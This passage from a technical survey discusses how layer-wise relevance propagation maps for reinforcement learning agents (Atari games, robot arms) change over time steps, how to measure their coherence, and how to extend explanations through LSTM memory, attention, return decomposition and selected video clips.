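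Another useful comparison is the distance, on clean observations, between a rule's maps for the best and second-best actions. If noise moves a map further than this distance, a viewer can't tell whether two maps differ because of the action or the noise. If the distance is close to zero, the rule can't distinguish the two actions, however stable its maps are.

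## Why relevance maps change from one time step to the next

At every time step, LRP runs the network on the current observation, takes an output and propagates its value back through the network. No propagation rule uses the previous map. *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts* (Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral) describes this as typical of explanations for data that arrive over time, where methods explain each interval independently and any smoothing comes afterwards.

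During a game, successive maps resemble each other only because the network's weights stay the same and successive observations are similar. An Atari agent's consecutive observations share three of their four frames. Studies of training, such as the one by Beylier and colleagues, instead kept the observations fixed while the weights changed. In a game, a difference between two maps can come from events on the screen, a switch to a different output, or how the maps are displayed.

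Some abrupt changes are appropriate. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the paddle in Breakout gains relevance only very briefly, as the ball gets close to it. To show a stretch of play in one picture, they summed each map's relevance along one axis and placed the results side by side, so that the ball's vertical movement appears as a line. Gradient maps produced a much blurrier version of this picture.

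### Alternation between nearly equal actions

In the earlier noise example with the small network, raising the background input x₃ from 0.10 to 0.15 switched the agent's action from left to right. If x₃ keeps alternating between these two values, the action alternates too. The table lists the z-plus maps, with values in the order ball, paddle, background.

| x₃ | Chosen action | Map of the chosen action | Map of "left" | Map of "right" |
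|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Left | (1.50, 0.27, 0.03) | (1.50, 0.27, 0.03) | (0.75, 0.91, 0.09) |
| 0.15 | Right | (0.75, 1.30, 0.20) | (1.50, 0.39, 0.06) | (0.75, 1.30, 0.20) |

If each map explains the chosen action, the most important input switches between the ball and the paddle at every step. If every map explains "left" instead, the two maps differ much less, and the ball is the most important input in both. But every second map then explains an action the agent didn't take.

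Explaining "right" throughout also gives fairly steady maps, so steadiness isn't a reason to prefer "left" either. In the maps for "right", however, the paddle ranks first both times, so the explanation a viewer sees depends on which action the user chooses to explain. Under the basic rule, the map of Q_left − Q_right avoids this dependence and, as shown earlier, attributes the switch to the background.

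Near-ties like this are common in some games. For an agent trained on Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best action values, while the average state value was about 15. The gap is less than 0.3% of the value that a relevance map for the chosen action distributes over the input. They studied training, where slight noise in the updates can reorder the actions and abruptly change the policy, but such a small gap also makes it easy for the chosen action to switch during a game.

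*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) describes the same kind of switching between successive versions of a network. Even a near-optimal Pong agent can keep changing its preferred action when several actions have nearly equal values. A training method that widens the gaps between action values reduced these changes. The paper supports the view that a new preferred action often makes no practical difference, although it doesn't cover successive steps of a game.

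### Changes in the size of the output

The scores in a relevance map add up to the output they explain, so total relevance rises and falls with that output. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point certain to arrive in 50 steps is worth 0.61 now, and one 10 steps away is worth 0.90. Over those 40 steps, total relevance rises by about half, even if the agent relies on the same objects in the same proportions.

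In Pong, action values can also cross zero. If an action value drops from 0.02 to −0.02, all nonzero relevance in a z-plus map changes sign. A red-and-blue map would switch entirely from one colour to the other, although the agent's expected return had hardly changed.

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues warn against misreading such jumps. SHAP estimates each input's average effect on the output across many combinations of known and withheld inputs. For an agent, the SHAP values of all inputs add up to the difference between its action and its average action.

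Engelhardt and colleagues give the example of Swimmer, a simulated robot with two rotors. One velocity reading from the robot's front tip had a large positive SHAP value for the first rotor until about step 10. The value then fell steeply and became strongly negative, and it rose steeply again at about step 25. The action jumped at the same moments, and the SHAP value of an input that contributes a lot to the action has to jump with it. They conclude that the reading was important throughout and always pushed the rotor in the direction it was going.

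This argument is based on one plotted episode and concerns SHAP. It also applies to LRP because it requires only that the values add up to the output, apart from a fixed reference. Plotting the output above the relevance curves makes such jumps easy to recognise.

Scaling the maps for display can also create apparent changes. If the user divides each map by its largest value, the two maps for "right" in the table become (0.82, 1.00, 0.10) and (0.58, 1.00, 0.15). The ball seems to fade, although its relevance is 0.75 both times. The paddle's relevance did change, but it looks constant because it is the largest value in each map and so always becomes 1.00.

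*Stream-R1* (2026), which uses saliency to train a video generator, scales each frame separately so that frames with low overall saliency keep some contrast. It stores each frame's overall level as a separate weight. A tool for viewing relevance maps could similarly show each map's pattern next to a curve of total relevance over time.

The alternative is to use one scale for the whole sequence. *Expresso-AI* (2026) does this for a network that looks for signs of depression in videos of people. Its scale covers 98% of the relevance values in a clip, so that a few extreme values don't darken everything else. The resulting maps were very smooth. Some smoothness of this kind may come from the display, since small differences between faint frames are hard to see on a scale wide enough for the brightest ones.

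### Relevance spread over stacked frames

LRP gives every pixel in each of the four stacked frames its own relevance, but the usual display adds these values across the frames. A moving ball is in a different place in each frame, so the summed map can be misleading.

Suppose the ball moves three pixels to the right at every step. At one step, it is at pixel 40 in the newest frame and pixel 31 in the oldest. At the next step, it is at pixels 43 and 34. If most of the ball's relevance shifts from the newest frame to the oldest between these steps, the brightest spot in the summed map moves left from 40 to 34, even though the ball is moving right and remains the most important object.

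It is hard to say whether such a shift is an artefact. The network needs both an older and a newer position to compute the ball's direction, and the propagation rule determines how relevance is divided between them. Showing the frames separately, or summing relevance by object, at least removes the false backward movement.

Agents differ in how much they rely on older frames. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the average size of the first-layer weights for the three past frames and the present frame in DQN agents for 55 games. The weights for the present frame are often larger. Three of the four games with the most weight on past frames were among eight that earlier research had identified as using memory.

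The w-squared rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their squared weights. If a filter's weights are all 2 for the newest frame and all 1 for the three older frames, the newest frame gets 4/7 of the neuron's relevance, or about 57%, and each older frame gets about 14%. This division is the same at every time step, so relevance can shift between frames only by moving to neurons with different filters.

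The maps for different frames can also highlight different objects, and adding the maps together would hide this. *The Game Imitation* (2017) gives an example from a network that learned to play by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. In one set of gradient maps, those for recent frames highlighted the player's character, Pikachu, while those for older frames highlighted the opponent, Mario. The network depended more on recent frames when danger was close, and more on earlier ones when the character was flying away and its trajectory mattered.

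### Changes that follow the task

Kim and Choi give the clearest example of relevance that changes for a good reason. They plotted the shares of relevance assigned to the camera image, joint positions and joint velocities at each step of a robot arm's movement. Using shares removes the effect of changes in the overall size of the torques.

The image's share of the relevance started high and then fell. As it fell, the share of the joint positions rose steeply and the share of the velocities also fell. The pattern was similar in every task, although each task had its own network.

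Guided backpropagation and relative attributing propagation, which scores inputs by the absolute size of their influence, showed the same trend as the corrected z-plus rule in undisturbed runs. For example, the share of the arm's own readings rose at the first step of the peg task under all three methods.

All three methods multiply by the value of the input, so they are less independent than they seem. Two do so implicitly, and Kim and Choi added the multiplication to guided backpropagation to make the comparison fair. As an arm slows down near its target, its velocity readings approach zero. All three methods would give velocity less relevance even if the network were still just as sensitive to it. Feeding the network wrong velocity readings early and late in the movement would show whether its reliance on them falls.

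The run in which Kim and Choi moved the target is better evidence of a real change. They moved it to a random point between the positions used in training, and the trend briefly reversed. At the moment the target moves, the arm's position and speed haven't changed, so new readings can't explain the sudden shift. But Kim and Choi used only the z-plus rule for this run, so they didn't test whether the methods agree there.

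In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) observed similar shifts in a robot policy that takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's own readings. Their method weights the network's attention scores by gradients, so it is related to LRP but is not standard LRP. When the instruction was "Rotate the faucet clockwise", relevance was weak and limited to the area near the faucet at step 0. By step 15 it was strong on the gripper and the handle, and by step 45, with the rotation nearly complete, it had weakened. The most relevant word in the instruction changed from "faucet" to "clockwise".

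A shared colour scale made the difference between weak and strong stages visible. Separate scaling could have made the map at step 0 look as intense as the one at step 15. Some of the highlighting was unrelated to the stage of the task. Corners of the image were also bright, which Agrawal and colleagues attribute to this type of network's known tendency to store general information in uninformative patches.

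They also tested the maps while the robot was working. At each new observation, they made a new map and hid the 10% of image patches with the highest relevance. Over 50 tasks, the success rate was 18.8%, compared with 65.8% when they hid random patches. The maps therefore found important regions throughout the task. To test whether the changes between maps matter, one could hide the patches that ranked highest at an earlier step. If that lowered the success rate just as much, updating the map at each step would add little.

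### Measuring coherence

Subtracting one map from the next is a poor measure of coherence when objects move. If the ball moves three pixels and its relevance stays at 0.5, the subtraction gives a loss of 0.5 at the old position and a gain of 0.5 at the new one, a total change of 1.0.

Video researchers have a measure that allows for movement. *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018) estimates how each part of the picture moves, shifts the next frame back accordingly and compares the two. Applied to relevance maps, the formula is

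E = Σₚ Mₚ · (Rₜ(p) − R̂ₜ₊₁(p))² / Σₚ Mₚ

where R̂ₜ₊₁ is the next map after shifting it back, and Mₚ is 1 for pixels visible in both frames and 0 for the rest. The movement has to come from the game frames, not from the relevance maps. *SolarRenderer* (2026) uses a recent version that blurs both pictures slightly before comparing them, so that fine texture doesn't count. That would help with grainy relevance maps, but on an 84-by-84 Atari frame even a slight blur could merge a tiny ball with its surroundings.

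*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) uses simpler measures for Grad-CAM maps of heart ultrasound videos. Three of them compare successive maps: their correlation, the distance their centre of mass moves, and the overlap between the top 20% of each. These suit a heart that stays in the middle of the picture, but in Pong, maps that correctly followed the ball would score badly on all three. The fourth measure is the share of relevance inside the heart chamber that the network has to outline. It adapts better to games because the outline can move with the object.

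None of these measures takes account of what the network is doing. A large change in the map is less suspicious if the output has changed a lot too, so the next step is to divide one by the other:

C = Σᵢ |Rᵢ(t+1) − Rᵢ(t)| / |Q(t+1) − Q(t)|

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of object i, wherever it is on the screen, and Q is the output the map explains. If relevance is conserved and the objects cover the whole frame, C can't be less than 1, because the changes in relevance add up to the change in the output. It equals 1 when no object gains relevance while another loses it.

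| Successive maps in the small network | Change in the map | Change in the output | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action, z-plus, x₃ from 0.10 to 0.15 | 1.95 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| "Left" throughout, z-plus, same step | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| "Right" throughout, z-plus, same step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| "Left" throughout, basic rule, x₃ from 0.01 to −0.01 | 6.03 | 0.03 | 201 |

In the last row, a hidden unit switches off, as in the earlier examples of noise in a single observation.

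A high value of C is a reason to inspect the map, but it doesn't prove that the map is wrong. For example, the ball's position may become less favorable to the agent while the opponent's becomes more favorable, so the action value stays about the same even though the reasons for it have changed. If the output doesn't change at all, C is undefined. Summing the changes over a whole episode before dividing avoids most of these cases.

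### Two related tests without agents

Ostrowski and colleagues propose a Temporal Consistency Index for a single series of explanation values, which could be the ball's relevance at each step. It predicts every value F from the earlier ones and lowers the score when the prediction is wrong:

F̂ₜ = (1 − λ)F̂ₜ₋₁ + λFₜ₋₁ + βdₜ₋₁

rₜ = (Fₜ − F̂ₜ) / s

TCI = 1 − the average of rₜ² / (τ² + rₜ²)

In these formulas, d tracks the recent trend, s is the median distance of the values from their median, and λ, β and τ are settings. The result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect consistency.

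The study tested the index on SHAP values for two classifiers, using simulated data that switched between stable and unstable periods. The classifiers stayed accurate throughout, and the largest penalties occurred where the behavior of the unstable data changed. The study did not involve agents or LRP.

The index has a serious gap for agents because it is calculated from the explanation alone, without the network's output. As with the stability measures, an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score. Gradual trends, like those in Kim and Choi's undisturbed runs, also score well, but the justified jump when the target moved would lower the score.

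Dividing by s also removes the size of a change from the index. In the alternating example, the ball's relevance in the map of the chosen action switches between 1.50 and 0.75. With λ = 0.5, β = 0 and τ = 1, a long series of these values scores 0.36. The paddle's relevance for "left" switches only between 0.27 and 0.39, but it also scores 0.36.

Higgs and colleagues compared explanations with the references they had built from the Lorenz-63 equations. The system's path has two lobes. A small disturbance usually makes little difference within a lobe, but near the crossing between lobes it can change the path completely. A correct explanation should therefore change quickly near the crossing.

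For six of the seven methods tested, explanations matched their references better where the system stretched disturbances most unevenly, which is typical of the crossing. The network's forecasts, however, were worse there.

This study doesn't involve agents either. It compares explanations at sampled points, not at successive steps, and its references describe the physical system, so a mismatch could come from an error in the network rather than in the explanation. An agent's policy has no equations that could serve as a reference. But Higgs and colleagues' warning about robustness also applies to agents. Near a tipping point, an explanation that changes sharply under a small disturbance may be correct.

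### Why the smoothest maps are not the best

Video restoration offers a parallel. *BlazeBVD* (2024), a paper on removing flicker, compares its method with another that had a slightly lower error on the motion-following measure but produced frames further from the true ones. The other method blurred the picture, which hid its errors.

Averaging relevance maps over time can do similar damage. Suppose the paddle in Breakout receives half the relevance for three steps, as the ball arrives, and none for the next twelve. An average over all fifteen steps gives the paddle a constant 10%, which is smooth but no longer shows when the paddle mattered. Methods that combine several steps into one explanation have to preserve this timing.

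A test of coherence therefore needs some time steps where the map should change and some where it should not. In Breakout, a researcher could move the ball at a recorded step from near the bricks to just above the paddle, redrawing all four stacked frames so that its path looks normal. Relevance on the paddle should then rise sharply. At another step, the researcher could recolour the score display, which had no measurable effect on play in Beylier and colleagues' control test, and the map should stay nearly the same. Heavy smoothing would hide the first change, and an unstable propagation rule might alter the map in both cases.

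## Explanations that cover several time steps

Separate relevance maps for each time step are not enough to explain a stretch of play. Researchers have extended explanations over time by passing relevance back through a network's memory, dividing an episode's return among its steps, pooling maps, or showing selected clips of play overlaid with maps.

### Relevance through an LSTM's memory

The standard Atari network receives four frames at a time, so its relevance maps can't reach back any further. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier observations. The best-known kind is long short-term memory (LSTM), which updates each of its memory cells at every time step:

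cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · zₜ

Here c is the cell's content and z is the new signal. The input gate i controls how much of the signal enters, and the forget gate f controls how much of the old content remains. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. An output gate controls how much of the content reaches the rest of the network.

LRP treats a recurrent network as a chain of copies, one for each time step, and propagates relevance back along the chain. The usual rules work for the weighted sums in each copy, but not where a gate multiplies a signal. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) compared four rules for dividing relevance between the gate and the signal.

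For example, suppose the weighted sum behind the gate is 2 and the one behind the signal is −1. After their activation functions, the gate is 0.88 and the signal is −0.76, so the product is −0.67. If the product's relevance is also −0.67, the rules divide it like this:

| Rule | Basis for the division | Gate | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | Everything to the signal | 0 | −0.67 |
| Equal | Half each | −0.34 | −0.34 |
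| Absolute | Sizes of the two sums, ignoring signs | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Proportional | The two sums with their signs | −1.34 | 0.67 |

The proportional rule gives the signal positive relevance even though the signal made the product negative. Signal-take-all avoids this. Its rationale is that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) points out that a gate's value still matters because it affects how much relevance the product receives. Deep Taylor decomposition also supports signal-take-all, because at the nearest point where the product is zero, the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged, so the gate gets no relevance.

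Arras and colleagues tested the rules on LSTMs with a single memory cell, which learned to add two particular numbers in a list. Signal-take-all assigned 99.95% of the relevance to those two numbers, compared with 54% for the equal rule and about 18% for the other two. When the task was subtraction, only signal-take-all and gradient times input correctly showed that the first number raised the result and the second lowered it. Signal-take-all was also among the best methods at finding the words that determined an LSTM's rating of a film review, while the other three rules did little better than chance.

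These models were not agents. The arithmetic results got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates may then store some of the numbers. That would undermine the reason for giving the gates no relevance.

Relevance also shrinks as it passes back through the memory cell, because it is multiplied by the forget gate's value at each time step. If that value is always 0.9, a signal from 10 steps ago keeps 35% of its weight, and one from 50 steps ago keeps 0.5%. This is faithful to the network, since the cell has lost the same proportion of the signal. Arras and colleagues propose an LSTM without forget gates to make relevance easier to trace, but an agent built that way might learn a different policy.

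### Relevance through attention

Transformers use attention instead of memory cells. They process a sequence of items called tokens, which for an agent could be its past observations. Attention gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived propagation rules for these steps:

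- **Weight times value:** half of the relevance goes to the weight and half to the value.
- **Scores to weights (softmax):** score i receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where xᵢ is the score, sᵢ is the resulting weight and Rᵢ is that weight's relevance.
- **Normalisation:** relevance passes through unchanged.

Suppose two past observations have values of 1.0 and 2.0, and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. If its relevance is also 1.1, the values receive 0.45 and 0.10, and the weights receive the same amounts. Scores of 2.2 and 0 would produce these weights, so the first score receives 2.2 × (0.45 − 0.9 × 0.55), or about −0.10, and the second receives 0. The first score's relevance is negative because more attention to the first observation would lower the output. The remaining 0.65 goes to a bias term and doesn't reach any input.

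An earlier version of LRP for transformers passed no relevance through the softmax, in effect treating attention weights the way signal-take-all treats gates. Its maps could therefore show what information from an observation the network used, but not why the network attended to that observation.

Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by deleting the most relevant tokens first, then the least relevant first, and measuring the gap between the two effects. When the language model Llama 2 predicted words in Wikipedia articles, AttnLRP scored 10.93, the earlier version 7.85 and gradient times input 0.18. On an image classifier, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the earlier version 2.53. But the earlier version scored 6.06 with the gamma rule added, so nearly all of the improvement on images came from that rule rather than from the new treatment of attention.

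Transformers also use a positional encoding to represent the order of their tokens. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding and so violate conservation. For an agent that attends to past observations, the missing relevance would be about when each observation occurred. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) extends LRP to Mamba, another kind of network for long sequences.

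There appears to be no published study that uses LRP to trace an agent's action back through a recurrent or transformer memory to past observations. Pandev applied LRP to an agent with a transformer, but its tokens were regions of the image, not past steps. The robot policy that Agrawal and colleagues studied has no memory of past observations. Their maps combine several steps, but these are stages in which the network refines one set of planned movements, not successive moments of the task.

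If someone did trace relevance through an agent's memory, a map could show that the agent turned left because of a door it saw 30 steps earlier. But each map would still explain only one action. For the next action, LRP would distribute that action's output over the whole history, and if the agent switched between actions with nearly equal outputs, the two maps could disagree, just as they do without memory.

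### Dividing the return among earlier steps

*RUDDER*, a training method for tasks where the reward comes long after the actions that earned it, starts from the result of a whole episode instead of one action. An LSTM predicts the return (the total reward) from the complete sequence of observations and actions. Contribution analysis then divides this prediction among the steps, and each step's share becomes its new reward. The best policies stay the same because the episode's total reward does not change.

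The paper considers LRP, integrated gradients and a third method for this division. The third, which is the preferred method, has the LSTM predict the final return at every step and takes the differences between consecutive predictions. If the predictions after five steps are 2, 2, 7, 7 and 10, the steps receive 2, 0, 5, 0 and 3, which add up to 10. The third step receives the most because it raised the predicted return the most.

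The difference between consecutive predictions depends only on what has happened so far. LRP and integrated gradients analyse the finished sequence, so the share they give a step can depend on later events, which makes the new rewards less consistent and harder to learn from. Subtracting consecutive predictions also tends to cancel errors in predicting the rest of the episode.

Another difficulty is that later observations may reveal the result. In an Atari game, an LSTM could predict the return from the score on the last screen. A faithful relevance map would then assign all the relevance to that screen and none to the actions that earned the points. *RUDDER* calls this the explaining-away problem.

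Arras and colleagues showed that the choice of gate rule can change which events receive relevance. In their task, an agent moves left or right along a line, collecting coins that count only after it has picked up a moneybag, and it receives all its reward at the end. They trained an LSTM to predict the return and propagated the prediction back to each step. Signal-take-all assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag, because the moneybag affected the prediction only by opening an input gate that let the LSTM count coins. The equal and proportional rules assigned relevance to the moneybag and the moves that led to it, though a little relevance remained in the memory cell.

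The rule that did best on arithmetic and film reviews therefore missed the most important event in this game. The results are compatible, because a gate can carry information in one network and only regulate it in another. But a user would have to know what the gates do before choosing a rule, and people often make a relevance map to find that out.

On Atari games, *RUDDER* improved the scores of PPO agents, most clearly where rewards were delayed. These results support it as a training method but don't test how well it explains an agent's behavior. The LSTM is also separate from the policy, so its shares estimate which steps led to the result, not what the agent was responding to when it acted.

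In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) used experiments to divide credit for a robot's success among its inputs in each phase of a task. They split a successful run into phases wherever the robot's movements changed markedly. They then reran the task many times from the same starting point, replacing one or more inputs during some phases with uninformative ones, such as an average image or an empty instruction. An input's score for a phase is its average effect on whether the robot succeeds, across many combinations of intact and replaced inputs.

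The most important type of input changed between phases in 25 of 30 tasks. This is better evidence of a real shift than a change in relevance maps would be, because removing an input affects what the robot does and what happens next. However, the method requires many runs. Estimating 12 scores, one for each of four types of input in each of three phases, would take more than 1,500 runs with the 128 random orderings that Kim and Park used. The scores also apply to a whole image over a whole phase, so they don't show which object in the image mattered.

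### Pooling maps over time or by object

Averaging relevance maps covers several steps with much less computation. Suppose a robot's target moves, and the camera image's share of relevance rises from 20% to 60% for three steps before falling back. The table compares the actual share with the average of the last five maps and an average centred on the current step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
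|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share (%) | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average of last five (%) | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 20 |
| Centred average (%) | 36 | 44 | 44 | 44 | 36 | 28 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Neither average goes above 44%. The average of the last five maps is still at its peak at step 5, two steps after the real peak ended. An average of the last n maps lags by (n − 1)/2 steps. Centring the window removes the lag, but requires a recording of what happens next. It also makes the share start rising before the target has moved, which a viewer could mistake for anticipation.

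Averaging the relevance maps from five time steps reduces fluctuations that are independent between steps by about 55%. SmoothLRP gets a similar benefit by averaging maps from noisy copies of a single observation. A time window, however, mixes different observations, and the agent may have acted for different reasons in each.

Averaging pixel by pixel also blurs anything that moves. If the ball moves three pixels per step, a five-step average shows five faint balls. Adding up relevance within each object before averaging avoids this, but positive and negative values can then cancel, so a ball with relevance of 0.5 on one edge and −0.5 on the other gets a total of zero. The object profiles of Beylier and colleagues also average over separate observations, so they contain no information about timing.

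The user must also choose whether to average raw relevance or the relevance shares at each step. Raw relevance gives more weight to steps with large outputs. Suppose the ball has half the relevance when the action value is 0.2 and a tenth of it when the action value is 1.0. Its average share is 30%, but it has only 17% of the total relevance across both steps.

### Selected clips with relevance maps

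One can show people clips of the parts of a game where the agent's choices matter most, instead of averaging over the whole game. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combines such clips with LRP maps and tests whether they help people understand Pacman agents.

They chose the clips with an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which scores the importance of a moment as

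I(s) = highest action value − second-highest action value

An earlier version subtracted the lowest value instead. That worked poorly in Atari Pacman because the agents had rarely tried some of the nine actions, and the values of those actions could be arbitrarily low. The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of play per agent and ranked them by importance. They took the top five moments, skipping any that looked too similar to one already chosen, and showed each with the ten steps before and after it.

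This choice of moments also suits relevance maps, because a wide gap between the best two actions makes slight changes unlikely to switch the action being explained. This advantage applies only to the central moment of each clip.

The maps used the argmax rule, which barely distinguishes between actions. To reduce flicker in the videos, Huber and colleagues showed a new map only on every fourth frame, when the agent made a decision, and blended from one map to the next on the frames between. Unlike a moving average, this leaves the maps at the decisions unchanged, but three out of four frames show a mixture of two maps that doesn't explain any decision.

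The study used three agents. One learned from the normal game score, one received reward only for eating power pills, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost ate it. The 133 participants, recruited online, each saw one of four kinds of video: random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without maps. They had two tasks:

- **Retrospection:** describe each agent's strategy and pick up to three objects that mattered most to it.
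- **Comparison:** watch two agents and choose the one that should play on the participant's behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player.

| Videos | Object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved object scores both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It significantly improved comparisons without maps (p = 0.014) but not with them (p = 0.18). Participants were also more satisfied with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in the retrospection task.

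The benefit of adding maps was much less certain, and no improvement reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Maps seemed to help people compare agents from random clips (p = 0.062), but made almost no difference with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. They did not improve object scores and may have lowered them for random clips. Written descriptions of the agents' strategies scored higher when HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips had maps, at 2.13 compared with 1.50 (p = 0.088).

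The better descriptions came mainly from participants who noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman, which counted as correct for all three agents. But the maps highlight that area, so participants could gain points by repeating what the maps showed, even if the maps were wrong about the agents.

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of their justifications in the retrospection task mentioned the highlighting, and even fewer did in the comparison task. Some people in pilot studies misread widely spread relevance as a sign of a good agent that considered more information, when the agent had not yet learned what was important. Participants with AI training did better with maps in the comparison task, but each group had only four or five of them.

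Huber and colleagues conclude that highlighting relevant pixels isn't enough to explain an agent to most people. The maps are harder to follow in video than in still images, and viewers also have to work out how a highlighted region fits into a long-term strategy.

### Explaining an action by what should follow

Relevance maps leave out what an action is expected to lead to. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, explain an action by predicting its outcomes at each future step. For an outcome o, such as a reward or whether some event happens, the expected outcome h steps after taking action a in situation s is

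Oₕ(s, a) = E[o at step h | start in s, take a, then follow the policy]

If the outcome is the reward, these predictions add up to the action value:

Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor. LRP divides the action value among parts of the current observation, while this method divides it among future moments.

One example is a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and can run out of fuel, with a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions show that the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and pick up the passenger at about step 18. A relevance map might highlight the fuel level in both cases, but it couldn't show that having one unit less changes the taxi's plan.

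The method can also compare actions. In another situation, driving south leads to a quick pickup but carries about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6, while driving east means refuelling first. South still has the higher expected return, and the predictions show at which steps it gains its advantage.

To make these predictions, Ruggeri and colleagues train an additional model for each event. When they checked the models against exact calculations, the average errors were very small, but the largest errors in an event's probability were 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for actions it didn't choose. Errors for rejected actions matter because comparisons depend on those predictions. The taxi's world is also small enough to store in a table, and the method has not yet been tested on inputs like Atari screens.

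It doesn't show which part of the observation led to a prediction, either. If a neural network made the predictions, LRP could divide one of them, such as the probability of refuelling within ten steps, among the inputs instead of dividing the action value.
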